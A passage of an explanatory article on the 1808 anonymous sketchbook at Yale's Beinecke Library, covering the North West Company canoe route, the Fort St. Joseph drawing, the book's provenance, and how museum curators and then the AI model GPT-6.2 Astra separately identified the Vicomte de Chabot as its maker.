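# The anonymous 1808 sketchbook at Yale and how its maker was identified

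## The canoe route from Montreal to Fort William in 1808

Yale University's Beinecke Library holds an unsigned sketchbook from 1808 (shelfmark WA MSS S-4271) whose drawings follow a journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Historians now attribute it to Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot (1780–1875), Vicomte de Chabot, a French nobleman who had served in the British Army. Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park in Thunder Bay, Ontario, and his colleague Shawn Patterson identified him first, while working on an exhibit. About two years later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra identified him independently. Zettek and Patterson had not yet published their finding when the historian Mark Humphries reported the model's result in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026). Two weeks later, *The Implications of Fast History* (Humphries, 2026) credited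 them with the earlier discovery.

The attribution of the unsigned sketchbook to Chabot is a reasoned judgement, open to revision. It depends partly on whether the places in the drawings and the few dates beside them match the movements of a known traveller in the summer of 1808. To judge that, it helps to know who ran canoes along this route, how fast they went, and who could get a seat in one.

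### The company and its summer meeting

The canoes belonged to the North West Company, a Montreal fur-trading partnership that began in 1779 as sixteen shares divided among nine smaller partnerships. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *History of the North West Company*, the company became a lasting business in the winter of 1783–84, under the control of Simon McTavish and the Frobisher brothers, with an annual trade worth about £100,000. Joseph Frobisher was still in Montreal in 1808, and his diary records Chabot's departure.

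Two kinds of partner ran the business from opposite ends of a long supply line. The Montreal partners imported the goods, raised the money and sold the furs. The wintering partners lived in the interior, each in charge of a trading district, and bought furs from Indigenous hunters. Lord Selkirk, a Scottish landowner and later an enemy of the company, wrote in 1804 that every partner outside the managing Montreal house had to spend two of every three years at a post in the Northwest. McGill Library's *The administration of the North West Co. and the wintering partner* quotes that rule and adds that nobody could become a partner without first working in the trade.

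Lake Athabasca, in the richest fur country, lay more than 4,500 km from Montreal by canoe, as Parks Canada's *The voyageurs* notes, and no crew could paddle there and back between the spring thaw and the autumn freeze. The company therefore split the journey in two. Each spring, large canoes carried trade goods from Montreal to the western end of Lake Superior, while smaller ones brought the winter's furs down from the Northwest. The crews exchanged cargoes at the lake and went back. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The North West Company* describes this as a two-stage transportation system.

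The company also held its annual meeting, the Rendezvous, during the exchange of cargoes, and every partner had a vote at it. This was the only time each year that men who had wintered a thousand miles apart could settle business in person with the agents who financed them.

For years the partners met at Grand Portage, on the lake's north-western shore. Grand Portage turned out to be on the American side of the border, and after the United States took effective possession of the district in 1796, the company needed a new site in British territory. It chose the mouth of the Kaministiquia River, a little way up the shore. Fort William Historical Park's *Historic Background* dates the first annual meeting there to 1803. The next year the company absorbed its main Montreal rival, the New North West or XY Company, and took over that firm's neighbouring post. In 1807, a year before the sketchbook's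 maker arrived, the company renamed the place Fort William after its chief director, William McGillivray.

### Who went

Most of the people on the route were paddlers. The history *Grand Portage* lists 50 clerks, 71 interpreter-clerks, 35 guides and 1,120 canoemen in the company in 1798, or about seven canoemen for each of the other employees. The canoemen, or voyageurs, were nearly all French Canadians from the farms and villages of the St. Lawrence valley. Those on the Montreal run signed on for a single season and went home for the winter. The men who stayed in the interior looked down on them and called them *mangeurs de lard*, pork-eaters, after their rations.

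Each canoe had a strict order of rank. The bowman, or foreman, commanded, the steersman stood at the stern, and the men in the middle obeyed both. A pilot looked after each group of four to six canoes, and the company put a *bourgeois*, the voyageurs' word for a partner, in charge of each brigade of twenty or thirty. Wintering partners had tea, coffee and chocolate among their rations, a larger baggage allowance, and servants or slaves. They could also travel in a "light" canoe, which carried them and their belongings but no freight.

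Passengers travelled in light canoes, which McGill Library's *The birch bark canoe* describes as express craft for important people, reports and news. On 16 June 1806 a North West Company light canoe cleared customs at Mackinac, the American post at the head of Lake Michigan, for the Kaministiquia. *Clearance, light canoe, North West Company, 16 June 1806*, in the online collection Maritime History of the Great Lakes, lists its cargo as "Passengers & baggage" and names William McGillivray, who left Montreal with Chabot two summers later.

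Several thousand people may have travelled this route in the early nineteenth century, but the great majority were voyageurs, whom Parks Canada describes as usually illiterate. Because the sketchbook has written captions, its maker was most likely a partner, clerk, soldier or guest. People in this much smaller group were also far more likely to be named in other people's diaries.

### The route, stage by stage

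Indigenous people travelled these waterways long before Europeans did, and the birchbark canoes used on them were an Algonquian design. French traders turned the chain of rivers and lakes into what The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Fur Trade Routes* calls the main "voyageur highway", and had extended it to the head of Lake Superior by the 1740s. Traders from Montreal took it over after the British conquest of New France in 1760. Morse (1968) surveyed the wider network in *Fur trade canoe routes of Canada, then and now*, written for Canada's National and Historic Parks Branch.

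The journey from Montreal to Fort William is a little over 1,000 miles (about 1,700 km), measured along the water on a modern map.

Canoe brigades loaded at Lachine, just upstream of Montreal, because rapids block the St. Lawrence above the town. From there they went up the Ottawa River. Roughly 120 miles from Montreal they came to Chaudière Falls, in the middle of what is now Ottawa, where the crews had to unload and carry everything around. The sketchbook has a view of these falls dated 8 June.

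The crews followed the Ottawa north-west for nearly 200 more miles to the mouth of the Mattawa, a smaller river coming in from the west. They climbed the Mattawa, crossed a low height of land and came out on Lake Nipissing. The lake drains west, so they now had the current with them as they went down the French River to Georgian Bay, the north-eastern arm of Lake Huron.

On Lake Huron the canoes kept close to the rocky northern shore and headed west for about 150 miles to St. Joseph Island. Fort St. Joseph, the most westerly British garrison in the region, stood at the island's southern tip. The British had built it after they gave up Mackinac to the Americans in 1796. Sault Ste. Marie was another day or so up the St. Marys River, where the water of Lake Superior comes down to Lake Huron through rapids. The North West Company had a post on the northern bank and a small lock that let canoes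 past the worst of the rapids.

The last stage was the longest, more than 400 miles around the northern shore of Lake Superior. Bad weather could keep a canoe ashore for days. In a light following wind, the men rigged the oilcloth that covered their baggage as a sail. To encourage such a wind, they scattered a little tobacco on the lake and called on *la Vieille*, the old woman of the wind, to blow.

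### How fast the canoes went

The freight canoe of the Montreal run, the *canot de maître*, was up to 12 metres long and 2 metres wide, with a crew of eight to twelve. It typically carried 65 packs of up to 90 pounds each, plus the men, their bags and their food. Paddling at about forty strokes a minute, a crew could cross a lake at roughly 5 miles an hour. According to McGill Library, a canoe could cover at most 100 miles in a day.

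The figure of 100 miles a day is best read as a record on open water, perhaps with a sail up. At 5 miles an hour, that distance would take twenty hours. Parks Canada gives the voyageurs' day as 14 to 16 hours of paddling, which would make 70 to 80 miles, and McGill Library's own account has the men sitting in the canoe for about twelve hours, which would make 60.

Travel on rivers was slower. At a portage each man had to carry at least two of the 90-pound packs on his back, with a leather strap across his forehead. After about ten minutes of walking, the men set their loads down and ran back for more gear. At less severe rapids the crew took out part of the load and hauled the canoe up on a rope, or sometimes poled it. All of this took hours, and the bark needed fresh gum almost every day to keep the water out. Loaded canoes took nearly four months to get from Montreal to Athabasca. Based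 on Parks Canada's figure of 4,500 km, they averaged only about 24 miles a day, including stops.

A light canoe was much faster. Chabot's party left Montreal on 6 June 1808 and reached Fort St. Joseph on 18 June, according to Humphries's findings as reported in Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026). The distance is roughly 600 miles by water, so the party averaged about 50 miles a day, mostly on rivers and much of it upstream. At that rate it would have reached Fort William around the end of June, in time for the summer meeting. The dates are also close to those of McGillivray's 1806 trip, when his canoe left Mackinac, some 40 miles from Fort St. Joseph, on 16 June.

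### Why a soldier or a nobleman might go along

No public transport ran to Lake Superior, so anyone who wanted to see the upper lakes had to travel with people already going there, often fur traders.

An officer had professional reasons to travel the route. Fort St. Joseph stood close to the American border, on the water that any force moving between Huron and Superior would have to use. In June 1807 a British warship, HMS *Leopard*, had fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake* off the coast of Virginia, and for months afterwards people on both sides expected war. An officer who toured the lakes in 1808 would have seen where it might be fought, though he may not have been travelling on duty.

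A visiting aristocrat was more likely attracted by the trip itself. The company's leaders travelled with cooks and good wine, and were glad to have a titled stranger to show off to. In Montreal, company partners had a dining club, the Beaver Club. Full members had to have spent a winter in the Northwest, but "strangers of distinction" could dine as guests. Dinners began at four in the afternoon. Late in the evening the members would sit in a row on the floor and paddle an imaginary canoe while singing voyageur songs. On one such night, about twenty people drank, broke or spilled close to 120 bottles of wine. McGill Library places the club's main run between 1785 and 1804, with a short revival in 1807, so the club is better evidence for the partners' habits than for anything Chabot did in 1808.

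Chabot fitted both descriptions, as he was a viscount who had served in the British military. He left Montreal for Fort William with McGillivray, after whom the fort was named, and William McKay, who was also in the North West Company.

### What the war destroyed

Britain and the United States went to war in June 1812. The next month the garrison of Fort St. Joseph captured Mackinac from the Americans and stayed there. In July 1814 an American expedition found Fort St. Joseph empty and burned it. A detachment then went up to Sault Ste. Marie, where it burned the North West Company's buildings and wrecked the canoe lock.

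American troops never reached Fort William, but in 1816 Selkirk, who by then had a large stake in the rival Hudson's Bay Company, captured it with a band of mercenaries and sent the partners he found there to Montreal for trial. The two companies merged in 1821, and the fort declined into a minor post. Thunder Bay Museum's *The Fur Trade and Fort William* records that its last building came down in 1902 to make room for a railway yard. The historical park where Zettek works is a modern re-creation, on a different site, of the fort as it stood in 1816.

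Fort St. Joseph survives as ruins and foundations. Visitors can walk among the buildings archaeologists have uncovered, but the purpose of some is uncertain. On a visit in 2019, Humphries was struck by how few pictures exist of the fort from its working years. The sketchbook contains one, with many of the buildings labelled.

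## The sketchbook's pages and its path to Yale

The drawing of Fort St. Joseph is on one of the sketchbook's 34 illustrated pages. Humphries describes an 84-page volume with a mottled leather cover, containing pencil and ink drawings and watercolours. Most of the pictures have captions, but only three have dates. The book is unsigned, so anyone trying to identify the artist has to work from the handwriting, the places in the pictures and the three dates.

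### The handwriting

The captions are short, but Humphries calls the handwriting highly distinctive. The capitals run underneath the letters that follow, and the d's have long tails that curl back around the whole word.

Many people in 1808 wrote a d with a stem that curled back to the left, so that habit alone would not identify anyone. A d that reaches back across an entire word is more unusual, especially in combination with the odd capitals. Comparison is difficult because captions contain few words, many of them place names, and two samples of handwriting can only be compared where they share letters. The Chabot diary provides ample handwriting to compare with the captions, with about 162 handwritten pages.

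The captions might also be someone else's work. Owners of albums sometimes labelled the pictures long after the artist had died, and in that case the handwriting would identify the owner. This is less likely here because the labels on the Fort St. Joseph drawing name individual buildings. The fort burned in 1814, and within a few decades hardly anyone alive could have known which building was which. Whoever wrote the labels had probably been there or been told by someone who had.

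The caption on that drawing, "Fort at St. Joseph's", is in English. This is a little surprising if the artist was a French nobleman, though less so for one who had served in the British Army.

### From Newfoundland to the Ottawa River

Humphries writes that the artist began the book in March 1808. The first picture is of the Newfoundland shore, seen from a passing ship.

Ice usually closed the St. Lawrence to shipping until late April, so a ship off Newfoundland in March could not have sailed straight to Quebec. It might have waited for the ice to clear or stopped at an open port such as Halifax. Alternatively, the artist may have started the book in March, at the beginning of the voyage, and seen Newfoundland some weeks later.

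In either case, the picture suggests that the artist came to Canada by sea that spring. This makes the North West Company's wintering partners and the soldiers already stationed at Fort St. Joseph less likely candidates, since they had spent the winter inland. The artist could still have been a Montreal merchant returning from London or a visitor from Europe.

The next pictures show the people and landscapes of Lower Canada, now the southern part of Quebec. They include a few churches, the fortifications at Chambly, and Sir John Johnson's house, south-east of Montreal. Johnson had led Loyalist troops in the American Revolution and at the time headed the British Indian Department in Canada. Chambly stands on the Richelieu River, which flows north from Lake Champlain and had been the Americans' invasion route in 1775.

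Both places were across the St. Lawrence, east of Montreal, and not on the way to Lake Superior, so the artist had time for excursions before the canoes left. Chambly would have interested a soldier, especially during the war scare that followed the *Chesapeake* affair. The drawing of Johnson's house may mean that the artist had introductions to the colony's leading families, but anyone could have drawn the house from the road.

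The view of Chaudière Falls, dated 8 June, is the first sign of the canoe journey. A light canoe at the pace of Chabot's party would have needed two or three days to get there from Montreal, so an artist travelling in one would have left on about 5 or 6 June. Chabot left on the 6th. A loaded freight canoe would have taken longer and left earlier, perhaps on the 3rd. The date narrows the search to people who went up the Ottawa in the first week of June, but several canoes may have done so.

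The pictures continue from the Ottawa to the Great Lakes. Few of them are dated, so most of the chronology has to be inferred from the order of the pages. Newfoundland, Lower Canada, the Ottawa and Lake Huron appear in the order a traveller from Europe would have reached them, which suggests that the artist filled the book along the way. Some pictures may still have been finished later than their position implies, because travelling artists often made a quick pencil outline on the spot and added ink or colour in the evening or after they got home.

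### The drawing of Fort St. Joseph

The fort is on folio 17r, the front of the seventeenth leaf. If the numbering begins with the first leaf, this is the 33rd of the 84 pages. If Chabot was the artist, he could have drawn it on 18 June, when his party arrived, or on his way back.

The British built Fort St. Joseph between 1797 and 1805, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Fort St Joseph National Historic Site of Canada*. It was a modest post with a blockhouse, a powder magazine, a bakery, a storehouse and a council house for meetings with Indigenous nations. The artist saw it three years after construction ended and six years before the fire.

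Humphries thought the drawing would interest the staff at the site because of its labels. Such a picture would be useful because the site was in poor condition. *A Study of Fort St. Joseph* (Emerson, Devereux and Ashworth, 1977) describes the University of Toronto's digs there in the summers of 1963 and 1964. The fire of 1814 had damaged the site, and bulldozers had torn up the ground in 1948. Four structures still had stone walls, up to ten feet high, but the archaeologists had to search for much of the rest. They used old military plans and aerial photographs, and in places they burned off the grass to reveal the outlines of buildings.

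With these methods they located the blockhouse, the guardhouse, the stores building, the powder magazine, an old bakery and a new one. They also traced the outer walls, the four corner bastions and the two gates, and recovered about 20,000 objects. Their field measurements agreed closely with the documents.

Foundations show where a building stood and how large it was, but they are much less help with its height and appearance, and sometimes with its use. For these, Emerson and colleagues used elevations (drawings of the buildings from the side) by the military draughtsman Duberger, dimensions recorded by Captain Bruyères, and a watercolour by the army surgeon Edward Walsh. They considered all three very valuable. They filled the remaining gaps by looking at Fort George and Fort York, assuming that British forts of the period were much alike. This method was reasonable but risky, because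 Fort St. Joseph was never as strong or as complex as either, and the army left parts of its defences unfinished.

A view of the fort by someone who was there in 1808 would have been a welcome addition to this short list. The labels could also help show what each building was for. Emerson and colleagues found one chimney structure that they called "problematical", and it is not the only ruin whose purpose is uncertain. The council house may be another, since it is missing from the list of major structures in the summary of the dig. If the artist labelled it, archaeologists would have a better idea of where to look.

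The year is useful too. Emerson and colleagues came to see Fort St. Joseph as a place in constant change as the army built it, altered it and let it decay. Their study spends more than sixty pages on 1798 to 1800 and only three on 1806 to 1811, under the heading "A Lull". This is partly because they discuss each building in full where it first appears in the documents, but less also seems to have happened at the fort in the later period. The drawing dates from the middle of that period.

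A drawing from life can be better evidence than official plans of which buildings stood at the fort. Parks Canada's *Fort St. Joseph National Historic Site* notes that the army did not construct every building it planned, and that its plans omit some buildings it did construct. A traveller sketching the fort would have had no reason to include a storehouse that was planned but never built.

Travellers make other mistakes. One building may have hidden another from where the artist sat, and an artist without measurements could easily have got the proportions wrong. A visitor who stopped for a day or two might also have misunderstood what a building was for. Archaeologists can only partly check the drawing against the foundations because they have excavated just a small fraction of the site.

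### The Walsh watercolours

Walsh's watercolour is the closest known parallel to the drawing. He was born in Waterford, Ireland, in 1756, studied medicine at Glasgow and Edinburgh, and came to Canada as surgeon to the 49th Regiment of Foot. He was stationed at Fort George, near Niagara. According to Miller's *Edward Walsh Watercolor Sketches Now Digitized*, he made his sketches between 1803 and 1806, and his views of Detroit and York (now Toronto) are among the earliest known of either place. Few earlier views survive even of York, then the capital of Upper Canada, so it is not surprising that there are so few of a small garrison on Lake Huron.

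Walsh also painted that garrison. Bridgeman Images' *A VIEW OF THE POST OF ST. JOSEPH* dates the picture to 12 July 1804, not quite four years before the sketchbook's artist passed through. A photograph on HMDB, an online database of historical markers, shows the picture reproduced on a Parks Canada sign at the fort.

Humphries writes that the sketchbook "uniquely depicts" a number of places on the Great Lakes that were soon destroyed. Fort St. Joseph is not strictly one of them, because Walsh had already painted it. The sketchbook adds a second view of the fort, from a later year, with the buildings labelled. Walsh's work overlaps with the sketchbook in other ways too. The catalogue entry for his *Sketches from nature made in Upper Canada*, a set of 16 colour plates at the University of Michigan's Clements Library, lists canoes, Lake Huron and Lake Superior among its subjects.

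Walsh's sketches and the 1808 sketchbook had very different histories after they left their makers. Walsh's have a hand-decorated title page, and the Clements Library can name him, his regiment and the years in which he worked. The library acquired them in 1939, so they had been in a public collection for more than twenty years when the Toronto archaeologists began to dig. The archaeologists made good use of Walsh's view but did not include the 1808 drawing among the pictures they singled out as valuable. If the sketchbook was already in private hands, they would have had little chance of hearing about it.

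### Two centuries without a named owner

No known provenance links the sketchbook to Chabot. If it had come from his descendants' library, for instance, that would have supported the attribution to him even without the captions.

Humphries writes that Yale bought the sketchbook from an antiquarian bookseller in 2020, after it had apparently been in private hands for decades. He does not name the bookseller or any earlier owner. In his December 2026 post, he says instead that Yale acquired it from "a private collector" less than two years before December 2022.

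Both descriptions of the seller could be correct, because booksellers often sell manuscripts on behalf of collectors or buy from them and resell. The dates are harder to reconcile. "Less than two years" before December 2022 means December 2020 at the earliest, so both statements are exactly true only if Yale bought the book in the last weeks of 2020. Yale may also have agreed to buy it in 2020 and received it the next year, or Humphries may have given a rough figure in one of the posts. Yale's purchase records would show the date, but until someone publishes them, the safest date is 2020 or early 2021.

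This uncertainty of a few months matters much less than the gap before it. About 212 years passed between the journey and the sale, with no named owner for any of them. The "decades" in private hands cover only the end of that period. If they amount to forty years, they began around 1980, which leaves more than 170 years with no information. If Chabot was the artist, he could have kept the book until he died in 1875, but that would still leave about 145 years without a known owner. It is also unclear which side of the Atlantic the book was on.

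A dealer's description might fill in some of this. Antiquarian booksellers usually write one for a manuscript like this, often including what they know about its previous owners. They also have a reason to suggest a maker, because a named artist tends to raise the price. If the bookseller did propose someone, Yale had not adopted the name by 2022, when its catalogue still listed the sketchbook as anonymous.

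### When scholars could see it

Humphries came across the catalogue entry that year while investigating who wrote *Travels and Adventures in Canada and the Indian Territories*, a book published under the name of the fur trader Alexander Henry. The entry gave the year and both ends of the route, which is much of the information needed to look for a traveller in other people's diaries.

The sketchbook was hard to find. It belongs to Yale's Western Americana collection (the "WA" in its shelfmark), where a historian of the fur trade might well search but someone studying French noble families in exile probably would not. A search for Chabot's name would not have found it either, because the library had catalogued it without a name.

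Yale sent Humphries scans of the sketchbook, which was not yet online in December 2022. For some time after that, people could see the drawings only by visiting the library, ordering copies, or getting them from someone who already had them. Parks Canada, for example, received the picture of the fort from Humphries in January 2023. By November 2026, the Beinecke Library had put the whole sketchbook on its website.

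Humphries told Business Insider on 25 November 2026 that a Yale librarian he had contacted welcomed the attribution to Chabot, but that the university had not yet acted on it. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, summarises the interview in *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026) and adds that Yale did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

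## Attempts to name the maker before November 2026

At least three people tried to identify the sketchbook's maker before GPT-6.2 Astra did. Humphries started in 2022 and made no progress. Zettek and Patterson started after Humphries shared one of the drawings, and they had Chabot's name by about the end of 2024.

### Humphries's search

Humphries is a professor at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, Ontario. He came to language models through large archival projects, including an attempt to digitise 10 million pages of First World War records, according to a Ukrainian account of his interview with the news site TechCrunch (Сизов, 2026, *Остання модель OpenAI розкрила історичну таємницю*).

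Humphries was well placed to work on the sketchbook. When he found it, he was studying Alexander Henry's *Travels*, which came out in 1809, a year after the journey in the drawings, and Henry was a Montreal fur trader himself. But the sketchbook lacked what the *Travels* had, a name on the title page to confirm or reject and a whole book of prose to compare with other people's writing. Humphries writes that he spent "many hours over the years" trying to identify the maker, without success.

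The distinctive handwriting would not have helped much at first. A historian can compare the captions with a letter or diary only after finding a candidate, and no archive indexes its papers by handwriting. The historian has to find the candidate through other records, such as a customs paper that names a canoe's passengers or the diary of someone who watched them leave, and then needs a sample of that person's writing, which may be on another continent or may not survive.

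The diary of Frobisher, a leading fur trader, notes Chabot's departure from Montreal. Chabot also kept a diary of his own, but it was much harder for a historian of Canada to find. According to Сизов, Humphries told TechCrunch that a 2014 doctoral thesis on refugees from the French Revolution had cited it in a footnote, for a purpose unrelated to the sketchbook. Humphries said historians of Canada and the fur trade would never have read that thesis.

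This is a good explanation of why Humphries missed the diary, but it does not fully explain why he missed the name. Zettek and Patterson named Chabot before they had the diary, so the thesis was not the only way to reach him. Still, a fur-trade historian might easily have passed over him. The obvious people to check first were traders and army officers, and a French viscount on a summer trip was neither a trader nor a member of the local garrison. Chabot is also a common surname in Quebec, so searching for it brings up many other people.

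The main difficulty was probably recognizing that sources scattered across different fields concerned the same man, since specialists in those fields seldom read one another's work. Access to the evidence was probably less of a problem, because GPT-6.2 Astra later identified him from sources that Humphries describes as publicly available.

### The drawing reaches Fort William

Humphries wrote to Parks Canada in December 2022 to offer help with the buildings at Fort St. Joseph, not to ask who the artist was. After some discussion, he sent the agency's field historian for Ontario a copy of the drawing and its Yale reference in January 2023, but he had no name to suggest for the artist.

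The drawing shows only one stop on the journey, but anyone who wanted to see the other pages now knew from the reference which library to ask.

Humphries and Parks Canada exchanged a few more messages, but he heard nothing about the drawing after the winter of 2023 and assumed it had gone no further. He went back to Fort St. Joseph with his family in the summer of 2026 and did not see it on display. He remembers thinking it could not have been very important.

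In the winter of 2023, a historian at Fort St. Joseph forwarded Humphries's material, which prompted Zettek and Patterson's investigation at Fort William Historical Park, at the other end of Lake Superior. Humphries learned of this only after his November 2026 post, so before then he had no reason to check whether the drawing had led to anything at another museum.

Parks Canada, a federal agency, runs Fort St. Joseph, while Fort William Historical Park is a branch of Ontario's Ministry of Tourism, Culture and Gaming. The park had an obvious reason to be interested in the sketchbook, because the artist had been travelling to Fort William and few visitors to the original fort left any pictures of their journey.

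### How Zettek and Patterson found Chabot

Zettek and Patterson identified Chabot while working on an exhibit at the park. Humphries says this was two years before his post, or around the end of 2024. That was a little under two years after the drawing left Fort St. Joseph.

The research did not necessarily take all of those two years. Zettek worked on the question as part of his job as a curator, and he and Patterson had an exhibit to prepare, so they could have spent a few days on the sketchbook or several months. Humphries says that Zettek had been working on the identification "for the past few years", which suggests that he continued working on it after he had the name.

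Zettek found the Chabot diary after the sketchbook was first attributed to Chabot, so the attribution must have started from other evidence, most likely evidence that put Chabot on the right route at the right time. The Frobisher diary could have shown this, though other people may also have gone up the Ottawa that week. The Chabot diary is much better evidence because it contains his handwriting and his own account of the trip.

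Humphries describes their research as remarkably similar to the model's. Both started with a name as a hypothesis and then tested it against the diary, which is a normal way to make an attribution. The first step therefore did not depend on finding an obscure manuscript, so it is less surprising that two people at a regional museum managed it.

Neither investigation copied the other, since Zettek and Patterson had finished the identification long before the model existed and had put nothing about it online. Their agreement with the model makes a careless mistake less likely. It is weaker support than two attributions based on entirely different evidence would be, because both may have relied on some of the same records, which could have misled them both.

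This account of their work comes from Humphries, who heard from Zettek after publishing his first post. Humphries had reason to be sceptical, since he had just written in November that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did, and two people had already reached the same name and found the same diary. His willingness to publish news that undercut his own claim makes the account more credible, even though he also used the news in his argument about AI.

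### Why the identification stayed unknown

Humphries failed to identify the maker because he did not connect the sketchbook with Chabot. He had not heard that someone else had made the connection because the exhibit could be seen only in person, and Zettek and Patterson had not published their findings or posted them online by the time Zettek received his article by email.

Museum research often appears only in an exhibit. A university historian who identified the artist would have had a strong professional reason to write an article, but curators have less reason to and usually less time. The staff at Fort William Historical Park serve visitors first, and its website describes it as a tourist attraction as well as a museum, with festivals, day camps, a campground and wedding facilities.

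Zettek and Patterson may also have had a scholarly reason to wait. Before Zettek found the diary, the attribution probably rested on circumstantial evidence, so it made sense to look for stronger evidence before announcing it. If so, waiting strengthened their case, but they lost the chance to announce the attribution first.

They could have made the name public without writing a full article. A search engine could have found a short post on the park's website, and a note in Yale's catalogue would have reached anyone who looked up the sketchbook. The catalogue was the most useful place for the name, because Humphries had discovered the sketchbook there.

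The lack of any online record also affected the test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Humphries had wanted an obscure problem with no solution online, so that the model could not look up the answer, and the sketchbook met that condition. He also believed that the problem was unsolved, but a web search could not establish that, and someone would have had to ask the people most likely to know.

With hindsight, Zettek, the curator at Fort William, was an obvious person to ask about a journey there, and an email to him before the November post would probably have settled the matter. But Humphries did not know that his drawing had been forwarded to the park, and he had drawn the wrong conclusion from Parks Canada's silence. Two colleagues in the same province had already solved the problem by the end of 2024, but their answer did not reach him.

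### Who should get the credit

Humphries published his first post on 24 November 2026. The next day, Nield (2026) reported the result for the technology site TechRadar in *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle*, whose headline credited the model with solving a puzzle experts had called "almost impossible". On 2 December, Сизов still presented the identification as the model's discovery and did not mention Zettek or Patterson. Readers of either article could easily have concluded that nobody had identified the maker before.

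Humphries corrected the record on 7 December, thirteen days after his first post. He said he was writing again because he wanted Zettek and Patterson to get credit for what he called a historically important discovery, and because he thought their story supported his view of what AI would do to his profession.

Zettek and Patterson were the first to identify Chabot, but Humphries published the name first. Scholars usually give priority to whoever publishes first, because other people can then check the work, and an unpublished finding is easy to claim afterwards. But they normally acknowledge an earlier discovery when it is not in dispute, and Humphries does not dispute this one.

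Humphries also deserves some credit for the human discovery, since his letter to Parks Canada led to it. Credit for the diary is also divided. The 2014 thesis had already cited it, but Zettek and the model each found that it could help identify the sketchbook's maker, which was a different discovery from the one in the thesis.

Some readers of the November post had objected that historians don't typically name the artist of a sketchbook. In December, Humphries answered that a professional public historian had been working on exactly this problem as part of his job. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks historians never do such work, but it is less useful for judging how common the work is, because Humphries had in effect set the task for the historians as well as the model. Zettek and Patterson took it up after he sent the drawing to Parks Canada.

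## How GPT-6.2 Astra reached Chabot's name

Humphries had not heard of Zettek and Patterson's work when he gave the same problem to GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. He had access to the model before its release and began testing it in late October, in the ChatGPT desktop app for Windows.

### The test

One of the jobs Humphries gave the model was to correct a transcription of an old account book, the Shipboy & Henry daybook. He had 8,002 transcribed rows and 353 images of the original. Over a few hours, the model checked thousands of quantities, prices, subtotals and account totals, using the arithmetic to find and fix misread figures. Two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, had done the same job less thoroughly.

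If the model named the wrong person, the drawings might not reveal the mistake the way a column that doesn't add up reveals one in an account book. The evidence to correct it would have to come from outside the sketchbook.

Humphries had also noticed that the model sometimes gave riddling answers that looked wrong at first but were technically correct. He suspects that this comes from its training on problems with definite answers, such as mathematical proofs, and that it happens when the model has to report a result based on incomplete evidence. Any answer about the sketchbook would rest on incomplete evidence. He consistently found the work behind the riddling answers sound, but that was easier to confirm for a ledger than for an attribution.

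He chose the sketchbook because he thought identifying its maker would be impossible, and he wanted to find the model's limits. He gave the model the task with what he calls "only minimal prompting". It worked from the images and publicly available historical sources, and named Chabot as the probable maker after 22 minutes and one second, by Radar Digital's figure.

The prompt was short, but Yale's catalogue and the captions gave the model the year and much of the route. The question also had a single answer, a person who had probably left some trace in the records of one summer. Humphries later said he had been looking for an "obscure but bounded" problem. Many historical questions, such as why the North West Company merged with its rival in 1821, are not bounded in this way and can't be settled by finding a name.

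Humphries says he hoped the result would be useful to readers whether the model succeeded or failed. But a failure would have attracted much less attention, so this one case can't show how often the model would succeed with other unsigned manuscripts.

### From the drawings to a name

The view of Chaudière Falls puts the artist on the Ottawa River on 8 June, so the obvious candidates were people who had left Montreal a few days earlier. The model found its first clue to the maker's identity in the Frobisher diary. According to Radar Digital, the entry for 6 June 1808 records that Chabot left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay.

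The date fits, since a light canoe could reach the falls in two or three days. The destination fits too, though "the interior" covers a very large area. McGillivray's presence narrows the destination, because in early June he would have been on his way to the summer meeting at Fort William.

That left three named men in the party, any of whom could have owned a sketchbook. Chabot is the most likely, because the early pages suggest someone who had just arrived by sea and was seeing the sights. McGillivray and McKay had both worked in the fur trade for years. McGillivray might have been returning from a business trip to London that spring, but he had much less reason to draw the churches of a colony he already knew.

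The entry seems easier to find now that someone has pointed it out. According to 凤凰网, Humphries told Business Insider that the documents the model consulted name hundreds of people, whom a researcher would have to check one by one. To check a name against the sketchbook, the researcher would need to know where that person was in the spring, in the first week of June and later in the summer. The researcher would quickly rule out many candidates, such as anyone who had wintered inland, but others would have left too few records to decide.

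Frobisher's entry is good evidence because he was in Montreal at the time and had nothing to gain from saying Chabot was in the canoe. But a departure date can't show that Chabot drew anything, and Frobisher may not have known or mentioned everyone who went up the Ottawa that week. The model needed evidence from Chabot himself to get further.

### From the name to a footnote

GPT-6.2 Astra first had to establish which Chabot had left with McGillivray, since the surname is common in Quebec. His place in the chief director's party suggests that he was a guest of some importance. The model settled on the Vicomte de Chabot, who spent part of 1808 in Canada.

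The next source, Juliette Reboul's *French Emigration in Great-Britain in Response to the French Revolution* (2014), had almost nothing to do with Canada. It is a University of Leeds doctoral thesis on how French exiles and their British hosts lived together after 1789 and influenced each other. The sources listed in the abstract include newspaper advertisements, passports and official returns of foreigners. Neither the abstract nor any chapter title mentions Canada or the fur trade.

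Chabot appears in the thesis as Louis-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, in a chapter on how the exiles' attitudes to home and exile changed. Reboul discusses his 1809 marriage to a daughter of the Duke of Leinster and names him as one of only two exiles she found who converted from Catholicism to Anglicanism. Nothing in these passages would lead a reader to an 1808 sketchbook of Lake Huron.

According to Radar Digital, the useful reference was in a footnote that cites a diary of Chabot's journey. A reader could easily have missed it, because Reboul's appendix of the memoir writers she studied lists Chabot's father, the Comte de Jarnac, but not Chabot.

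The thesis is free to read in an online repository that Leeds shares with the universities of Sheffield and York. This helps explain how the model could find a reference that Humphries had missed. Software can search the full text, including the footnotes, and opening a document that will probably be irrelevant takes very little time.

The next step was to trace the footnote to an actual manuscript. Reboul's bibliography lists the family's papers as the Fonds Jarnac-Lasteyrie, a set of microfilms at the French national archives in Paris. It gives the reference number 529MI, but her footnotes to letters in the same collection give 729MI, so one is presumably an error. Radar Digital places the diary on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection, with copies at Cleveland State University in Ohio. The two collections are probably connected, because a daughter of the Marquis de Lafayette married into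 the Lasteyrie family, and her descendants could have inherited papers from both families.

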